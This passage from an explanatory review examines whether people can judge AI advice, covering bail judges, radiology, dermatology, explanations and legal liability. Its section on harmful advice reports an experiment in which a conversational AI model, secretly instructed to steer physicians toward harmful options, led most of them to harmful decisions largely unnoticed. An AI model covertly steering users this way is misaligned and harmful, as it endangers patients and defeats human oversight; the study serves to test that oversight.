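That count makes explanations look weaker than they were. In three of the 11 wins, people saw highlighted words or example reviews without the machine's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. Seven more wins came from the beer and book reviews, and although they all point the same way, any one of them could be due to chance. The clearest win over an explained recommendation was among dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer. Explanations made them no more accurate than a recommendation alone did, and the tree scored about 3 points higher.

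All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51.1% of the time and the machine 87%. The second person therefore did little better than chance, and had to decide about half of all cases. The formula gives an accuracy of about 70% here, 17 points below the machine. The largest loss, of 6 points, was to a display that gave no reasons. It showed the machine's answer and said how accurate the machine was, which is what people most need to know when they can't do a task themselves.

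### When the machine is wrong

The tree is a weaker safeguard against the AI's mistakes than a single person who is reluctant to accept its advice. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the tree is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time and all mistakes are equally serious.

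It does badly in these cases because people and machines often find the same cases hard. In disputed cases, someone judging afresh sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but also 53% of the time when it was wrong.

Putting those two rates into the worked example lowers the score from 84.7% to about 82.5%, slightly below the machine's. The procedure also did worse than the machine alone on all six datasets in the earlier study, even for predicting rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than people. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy would have done better to let the machine decide, if it could.

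If some mistakes are worse than others, the organisation can adjust the machine. Berger and colleagues point out that many systems produce a probability, and someone has to choose the level at which it counts as a "yes". In cancer screening, a hospital could set that level low, so that the machine raises an alarm even when the probability of cancer is small. Two people would then have to agree that the patient is healthy to dismiss the alarm. An investor who fears bad purchases could set the level high, and require two people to approve any purchase that falls below it.

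The extra labour matters less when more than one person already judges each case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, so a screening programme could use the tree to save work. The machine would replace the second radiologist unless it disagreed with the first. But a clinic with one doctor on duty would have to find another doctor for every disagreement, perhaps while the patient waits.

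## The case for keeping the human veto

Deferral and the hybrid confirmation tree both limit one person's power to reject a machine's advice. Defenders of that power point out that people often know things about a case that the machine doesn't. People and machines also make different mistakes, so a person can catch errors that the machine can't. A person can answer for a decision to a patient or a court, and can stop using a system that has gone wrong.

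Part of this argument has little to do with accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions faulty data and unusual cases as reasons to let judges override an algorithm, but it also mentions the view that human decisions are morally better and more legitimate. If defendants have a right to a decision by a person, a few more mistakes may be acceptable to protect that right. Evidence about accuracy can show how many more mistakes to expect, but not whether the right exists.

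### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who made the case for statistical formulas in 1954, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to have affected the data behind it, so you should predict that he will stay at home.

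The broken leg is *private information*, a fact that the person has and the machine doesn't. Such a fact doesn't by itself justify an override. If there are only two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override makes sense only when the machine is more likely to be wrong than right. The broken leg easily meets that condition. But if you know only that the professor slept badly, and this lowers the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to 75%, you would still be wrong three times out of four if you overrode the machine, even though you know something relevant that it lacked.

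Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. The broken-leg argument therefore depends on whether people can tell a fact that justifies overriding the formula, such as a broken leg, from one that doesn't, such as a bad night's sleep.

### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, then recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

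A judge who agrees with the algorithm's risk ranking might still override it to release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared that decision with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores.

The researchers also faced the selective labels problem, which is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants with scores below a given level, the researchers measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges. They then extended that trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone in the group.

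On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The two groups of judges differed in how they used private information. Less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings a pretrial officer had added to the file. They were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey about setting money bail, they put far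 more weight on demographic factors such as race, whereas the successful judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The successful judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results support the veto in principle, because some people do recognise when a fact the algorithm missed makes its advice wrong, but they offer much less support for giving the veto to everyone. A court couldn't easily reserve it for the best judges, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show who the best judges were. There were about six of them (ten per cent of 62), and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence about what they do better only suggestive.

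Much of the private information in this court was already in writing. Judges usually decided from a report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A newer algorithm could use some of what the successful judges noticed, such as the officer's warnings, although someone would still have to write them down. Such short hearings also weaken the claim that human discretion gives each defendant individual attention.

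### Brain scans in Moscow

The human veto looks much better when the person is more accurate than the machine. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,409 head CT scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, 1,101 of which showed a brain haemorrhage. Each scan had gone through one of three commercial AI systems, and radiologists could look at the results before writing their reports. Two experts later decided what each scan showed.

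The radiologists missed 12 haemorrhages and the AI systems missed 45, with no haemorrhage missed by both. The AI systems also raised 293 false alarms, compared with four by the radiologists. From these figures we can work out who was right when they disagreed:

| Disagreement | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a haemorrhage, radiologist doesn't | 293 | 12 |
| Radiologist reports a haemorrhage, AI doesn't | 45 | 4 |

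The radiologists were right in 338 of 354 disagreements, so letting these AI systems decide alone would have been a serious mistake. Even so, with the decision left to them, the radiologists missed 12 haemorrhages that the AI had found. Khoruzhaya and colleagues don't know why the radiologists didn't use those findings. The radiologists may have rejected them or never looked at them.

The researchers take the lack of shared misses as a sign that people and AI fail in different ways. That may be true, but there were too few misses to show it. The radiologists missed about 1% of haemorrhages, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, we would expect them to miss only about half a case of the 45 the AI missed, and there would be no shared misses about 60% of the time. The experts had also seen the radiologists' reports and the AI results, which could have made them more likely to overlook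 a bleed that neither mentioned.

The study doesn't show how much the AI helped either, because it had no comparison group of radiologists working without AI. The researchers recommend using AI as a second reader, with a radiologist checking all its positive findings, perhaps at the end of a shift to avoid constant interruptions. Radiologists would keep their veto but be less likely to ignore the AI by accident.

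### Stopping a faulty machine

A veto also helps protect against malfunctions. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with help from an algorithm. A technical glitch sometimes made it show the wrong risk score. The staff's decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's assessments since its introduction, but staff were less likely to follow it when the score it showed was wrong. They evidently used other information about the calls as well as the score.

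We can estimate the value of this insurance with the earlier example, in which the person is right 70% of the time and the machine 85%. Suppose a bad software update lowers the machine's accuracy to 60% and the person, unaware of this, accepts correct and incorrect advice at the same rates as before.

| | Machine alone | Person with the machine's advice | Share of cases the person overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
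| Machine works normally | 85% | 76.6% | 25% |
| Machine is faulty | 60% | 70.5% | 34% |

The veto lowers accuracy by 8.4 points when the machine works and raises it by 10.5 points when it doesn't. On accuracy alone, the machine would have to be faulty about 44% of the time for the veto to be worth keeping. But overrides also rise by about a third when the machine is faulty. An organisation that counts them could notice the change, find the fault and switch the machine off. Much of the veto's value may therefore depend on whether anyone monitors overrides.

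### Harmful advice that doctors followed

A veto can stop bad advice only if the person notices that something is wrong. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested this with 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injuries and similar emergencies). The physicians worked through anonymised cases from that field, making a decision about diagnosis or treatment at each step with help from a conversational AI model.

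Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to guide the physician towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Model with helpful instructions | Model with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
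| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The physicians had the final say throughout, and clinical experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, while 49 did. Only two physicians suspected that the model was systematically steering them.

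This experiment shows what could happen if an AI model were working against its users, not how often that happens. Both conditions involved AI, so it also doesn't show how well the physicians would have done alone. It is still strong evidence against treating a doctor's approval as proof that a system is safe. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another experiment, in which physicians resisted incorrect advice that came with a convincing rationale. Resisting one bad recommendation may be easier than noticing that a whole conversation is misleading.

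### Wrong labels and visible outcomes

If doctors can't spot bad advice at once, they might learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this under unusually favourable conditions in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Across two experiments, 223 people who said they worked as doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. Participants chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

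The patients' labels did not affect whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
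| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors treated more of the patients with the "high sensitivity" label and thought the drug worked better for them. In the first experiment, about 13 of the 30 patients in the other group went untreated, so roughly seven fewer recovered than if all 30 had been treated.

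Following the labels also made them look right. Because the doctors treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. To see that the difference came from the treatment, a doctor would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and untreated with untreated. In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often, yet the doctors still believed the labels. They had left few "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little chance to find out that those patients recovered just as well without the drug.

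Deferring to the labels at first was reasonable because the doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an established classification is often good practice. In practice, doctors also have patient histories and their own knowledge. But they rarely get feedback this quick or clear, so they may find it even harder to discover that a machine's labels are wrong.

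### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The Act also contains a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much, but none about rejecting correct advice.

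These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act also deals with explanations, but mainly for the person affected by a decision. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) reads it as giving patients grounds to demand a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions shaped by high-risk AI, and notes that it doesn't define what such an explanation must contain. The right may be narrower than that, because the Act's text attaches it to the high-risk uses it lists, and so may not cover diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. An explanation that satisfies a patient's legal claim also may not help a doctor judge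 the advice before deciding.

Keeping a human in charge can weaken a patient's right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. As Ankolekar points out, a doctor usually makes the final decision in clinical care, so the rule may not apply.

### When disagreeing becomes a legal risk

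Defenders of the veto value having someone to hold responsible, but fear of blame can make that person less willing to use the veto. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November on experiments with mock jurors in simulated malpractice cases. The main study, published in 2025, had more than 1,300 participants (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

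Jurors considered two cases, one about a brain bleed and one about lung cancer, in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality and the patient had suffered serious harm. If an AI system had detected the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They were less likely to do so if the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes also reduced the share who sided with the patient, presumably because rejecting an alarm looks less careless to a juror who knows that many alarms are false.

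These were hypothetical cases, and there are few real precedents. But a doctor who expects juries to think this way has a reason to follow up every alarm, because an unnecessary scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that this will encourage *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves.

The Moscow scans suggest how that would affect both kinds of error. If the radiologists had accepted every AI finding of a haemorrhage, they would have caught the 12 they missed and added 293 false alarms, or about 24 for each extra haemorrhage. That might be worthwhile if accepting an alarm only means a second look, but not if it means surgery. The pressure could also cause misses, because a radiologist who knows that jurors are more lenient when the AI agrees has less reason to keep searching a scan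 that the AI has marked normal. The AI systems in Moscow missed 45 haemorrhages that radiologists found. Legal pressure of this kind shifts only response bias, so it reduces under-reliance by increasing over-reliance.

Evidence from bail decisions suggests that real professionals respond to this sort of incentive. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's interpretation is that judges faced less blame for a mistake because they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime. Whether this effect improves decisions depends on whether the recommendation is right.

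Hospitals could reduce the pressure by changing how radiologists work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a hypothetical case from the same researchers' earlier work. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. But a second review takes time, and a hospital might adopt it for its effect on juries even if it did little for patients.

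The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, wants to change the law instead. In November 2026 it called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The liability protection would mostly help doctors who accept bad advice. Unless it also covered doctors who reject advice for a good reason and turn out to be wrong, it would make accepting AI advice even safer for them legally.

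## Do explanations improve people's judgment of advice or only their willingness to take it?

A human veto is most useful when the person can tell good advice from bad, and supporters of explanations hope that explanations will help people do this. Researchers often test this by comparing people's accuracy with and without explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 16 measured accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance.

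Accuracy alone can't show whether explanations improve people's judgment, because it can rise simply when people accept more advice, as the earlier formula showed and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) also points out. To illustrate, suppose the gatekeeper from the earlier examples gets one of two imaginary explanations. A persuasive explanation makes them accept 20 percentage points more of both correct and incorrect advice. An informative explanation helps them tell correct from incorrect advice without changing their response bias. Discrimination is again *d′*, the distance between the hit rate (HR) and the false alarm rate (FAR) in standard deviations.

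| | HR | FAR | *d′* | Accuracy if person is 70% accurate and machine 85% | Accuracy if both are 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| Informative explanation | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 79.5% | 84.6% |

When the machine is more accurate than the person, both explanations raise accuracy by about three points, but the persuasive one leaves the person slightly worse at judging advice. When the person and machine are equally accurate, only the informative explanation helps. Both explanations also reduce under-reliance, so measuring that alone wouldn't distinguish them.

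### Accepting too little and accepting the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues measure the two problems in the same units as accuracy. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the machine's. *Reliance loss* is how much worse the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to accept advice as often as the person did. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the gap between the person and the ideal decision-maker, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

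An ideal decision-maker, who always knows whether to accept the advice, would score 95.5% with the machine that is 85% accurate. The gatekeeper without an explanation accepts 30% of contested advice. An ideal decision-maker limited to accepting the same share would score 80.8%, so the reliance loss is 14.7 points. The gatekeeper actually scores 76.6%, and the further 4.2 points are the discrimination loss. The persuasive explanation cuts the reliance loss to 7.5 points but doubles the discrimination loss to 8.4. The informative explanation reduces both, to 13.1 and 2.9 points.

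Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People accepted somewhat too much advice, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all their loss was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind. The ideal decision-maker in the main calculation was unrealistically good, because the researchers fitted it to the same answers they used to score it. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version.

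Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-analysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people across all three of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with AI advice did worse than people working alone. The gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, and were only 21–38% of what people could have gained by always choosing the better answer. People varied almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how well they judged the questions.

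Berger and colleagues looked more directly for changes in discrimination and response bias. Across the 16 versions of explained advice mentioned earlier, they found no clear pattern of better discrimination or greater readiness to accept advice. Critics expect explanations to persuade people, so the lack of a clear increase in acceptance doesn't fit their view either. But for most of these versions, they had to estimate acceptance by comparing different groups of people, which could hide a modest change of either kind.

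Conversation with an AI model may work differently from a fixed explanation. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people who answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning alone, and then with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People improved even on questions that the AI model couldn't solve alone. They may have asked about a step they doubted, which a fixed explanation doesn't allow. But the AI model may also have found an answer during the conversation that it missed when tested alone. The tasks and participants also differed from those in Bansal and colleagues' study, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue.

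### When a team can beat both of its members

Some researchers measure synergy instead of accuracy, but that doesn't isolate discrimination either. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when synergy occurs. Suppose the person keeps any answer that the machine agrees with. The team then beats both of its members if, and only if, two conditions hold:

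- The person's overrides correct the machine in more cases than they reject a right answer.
- The person's changes of mind fix a mistake in more cases than they introduce one.

The first condition follows from the earlier formula for the team's lead over the machine, and the second comes from applying the same reasoning to the person's own answers. If the machine is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the machine also beats the person, so the team only needs to meet the condition on overrides.

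Campagner and colleagues tested this on seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors answered before seeing AI advice. Their published counts also let us calculate how well the doctors judged the advice. The acceptance rates below cover cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | *d′* |
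|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% | 0.33 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% | 0.83 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 0.68 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% | 0.62 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% | 0.34 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% | 1.08 |
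| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% | 2.15 |

Synergy appeared in the last three tasks, the only ones where doctors were more accurate than the AI. Doctors judged advice about heart traces far better than advice about colitis (0.83 against 0.34), yet of these two tasks, only colitis showed synergy. More than half of the colitis team's small improvement over doctors alone came from cases where the doctor and the AI had started out both right or both wrong, so telling good advice from bad can't explain that part of the improvement. Perhaps the doctors benefited from looking at the case again.

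Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. But on the knee scans, doctors who were wrong kept their answer 84% of the time when the AI was right, which suggests they weren't too submissive. In all four tasks, doctors were also wrong in most of their disagreements with the AI, like the less accurate gatekeepers in the earlier examples.

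### Skin disease, lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease, with separate results for correct and incorrect advice, for several kinds of explanation, and for people with different training. It was released as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a new title.

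In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images. With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

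| What people saw | Overall change in accuracy | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 points | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 points | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 points | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations led to the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six. At these rates of help and harm, they would have done worse than the bare recommendation if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. The differences in overall accuracy between formats could be due to chance, but the extra harm from written explanations of wrong predictions was statistically significant.

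We can roughly separate discrimination from response bias by assuming that, without AI, people were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong. On that assumption, adding written explanations to the bare recommendation raised HR from about 0.28 to 0.44 and FAR from about 0.21 to 0.30. Response bias fell from 0.69 to 0.33, while *d′* rose only from 0.24 to 0.37. So the explanations mainly made lay people more willing to accept advice, though they may also have improved discrimination slightly.

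Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations had an especially clear advantage over heat maps and similar images among low-quality explanations, so people evidently weren't responding only to good reasons. In one case the AI misclassified an irregular mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation for this diagnosis was that its two halves didn't match. A lay person could see that this was true but not that harmless moles can also be lopsided.

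The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The recommendation alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7 points), but the difference between them could be due to chance.

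Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is hard to judge because the physicians started out right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have accepted bad advice without becoming less accurate.

The physicians also made poor use of correct advice. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but with its help only 33% of their first diagnoses were right. So when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first at most about 40% of the time. The right answer was among their three diagnoses in about 60% of all cases, so they often listed it lower down. This looks more like the general reluctance to take advice that people show in other experiments than like skill at spotting the AI's errors.

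Written explanations helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence follow their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). A doctor who knows when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, but this experiment could not measure that benefit.

A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience matters, because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants *deferential* if they were right only when the AI was right. More students than physicians were deferential, and deferential people had been less accurate without AI. But each participant saw only two or three mistakes by the AI, so someone could easily get all of those cases wrong without following the AI. Less skilled people are more likely to do so, so this measure would link deference to low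 skill even if nobody followed the AI.

Some participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw it first and later reviewed their answers with the advice hidden. The order made no difference to final accuracy in either experiment. Seeing the advice first was associated with 19 points more deference among physicians who read written explanations and about 8 points more among lay people, though the increase among lay people could be due to chance.

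News accounts of the published paper present some of these findings with more certainty than the preprint does. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction, although in the preprint that result could have been due to chance. Columbia DBMI presents it as a clear finding that people in both groups deferred more if they saw the advice first. But the preprint's abstract claims that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right, while Columbia reports only that their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, which fits the results better.

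### Learning from outcomes

People might need practice before they can use an explanation. For example, someone who is told the right answer after each film review could notice that the AI is often wrong when it highlights praise for the actors, and then use the highlighted words to predict its mistakes. They couldn't discover this pattern without being told the right answers.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the 74 studies from the original meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies told participants the right answers during the main task. The table gives the average synergy in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

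| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Teams that received explanations without feedback clearly did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams that received both tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. Among results with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

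These comparisons are between studies, and none of the ten studies with feedback compared people who received it with people who didn't. The studies with feedback could differ from the others in ways that also affect the result. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger, Burton and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's other factors to the model one at a time. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out the influence of unrecorded differences.

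The positive estimate also depends on only 24 results from four studies. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI and the participants were evenly matched, which made synergy much easier to achieve with or without explanations. Because everyone in that study received feedback, its results support the link in the re-analysis between synergy and explanations combined with feedback. But the study's own comparison did not show that explanations contributed to the synergy.

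The evidence that people learn from feedback is somewhat better. In three studies that had published enough data to follow participants from case to case, people gradually learned to agree with a better-performing AI only if they had informative signals about when to trust it. Where outcomes arrive years later, as in breast screening, an organisation could let people practise on old cases with known answers.

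### What an ideal decision-maker would need

Poor results in an experiment may reflect missing information rather than poor judgment. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't fault people's decisions unless a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the same information. Of the 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those gave participants enough information for that in at least one condition.

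For example, a participant might see a photograph of a mole, the prediction "melanoma" with 62% confidence, and a heat map. To choose well, a rational person would need to know three more things:

- how common melanomas are among the photographs
- how often the AI is right when it gives this prediction and level of confidence
- how the researchers will score a missed melanoma compared with a false alarm

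Researchers can supply the first two by showing a set of past cases with the AI's predictions and the right answers. If they supply none of this, two sensible people may guess differently and reach different decisions, and nobody can then say which of them relied on the AI too much. In that case, a mistaken diagnosis doesn't show that the person reasoned badly.

This criticism weakens claims that people can't judge advice. It also fits the feedback results, since outcome feedback is one way to find out how often the AI is right. But it doesn't show that explanations work as organisations use them now. Doctors often don't know how accurate an AI system is on patients like theirs, so an experiment that withholds this information may predict their behaviour quite well. If an explanation contains no evidence about whether the advice is right, it won't help even a perfectly rational person judge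 it.

In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of the fake hotel review experiment, people who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heat map, though the two groups had similar reliance losses. The re-analysis also shows that the experiment was a poor test of synergy, because even the ideal decision-maker gained very little over always following the AI.

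### Why the favourable and unfavourable studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies would exist even if explanations only made people more willing to accept advice. Several studies found benefits in settings where accepting more advice was bound to help. All the advice was correct in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and GPT-4 outperformed the radiologists in the one by Spitzer and colleagues. When Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, the benefit disappeared. The proposal evaluators studied by Lane and colleagues did worse mainly when the AI wrongly recommended rejection.

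Differences in expertise explain less than the skin-disease results suggest. Two studies of dermatologists used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning. In Chanda, Hauser and colleagues' *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but not their accuracy, as Berger and colleagues found. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

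So specialists in the same field can benefit in one study and not in another. Lane and colleagues' evaluators also included 72 experts. People may still need expertise to use some explanations, but there is little evidence either way, because 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices.

Feedback doesn't account for the disagreement either. Participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues received feedback after every case, yet explanations didn't raise their overall accuracy. Feedback may help people learn from a useful explanation, but it can't add evidence to an explanation that has none. People may also need more than 20 or 50 cases to learn when an AI system fails.

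More of the results fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them than the idea that they only persuade people to take the advice. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations that people could check reduced over-reliance, whereas persuasion should have increased it. Most of the 16 versions that Berger and colleagues examined didn't give people enough information to work out the right answer, and neither did GPT-4V's remark about the lopsided mole.

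Expertise also matters in this account, because checking takes some knowledge of the subject. The account's main weakness is still that researchers have mostly judged checkability after seeing the results.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test these accounts together on head CT scans with known diagnoses. They would recruit radiologists and trainee doctors and tell everyone how accurate the AI is and how each kind of mistake would be scored. Participants would answer first, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer, so the researchers could see each time someone accepted or overrode the advice.

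Chance would decide whether each participant saw a bare recommendation with a confidence score, the same recommendation with the suspected bleed marked, or the recommendation with a fluent paragraph that doesn't say where the bleed is. Chance would also decide who received outcome feedback. Another group would see the advice at once, to find out whether answering first changes the result. The accounts predict different outcomes:

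| Account | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Explanations only persuade | Marks and paragraphs both increase acceptance, and *d′* stays the same |
| Explanations help when people can check them | Marks raise *d′*, and paragraphs don't |
| Explanations help only experts | Marks raise *d′* for radiologists but not for trainees |
| Explanations help people learn from feedback | *d′* rises over time, but only when people receive both an explanation and feedback |

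More than one of these accounts could be right. For example, marks might raise *d′* for everyone and raise it further with feedback.

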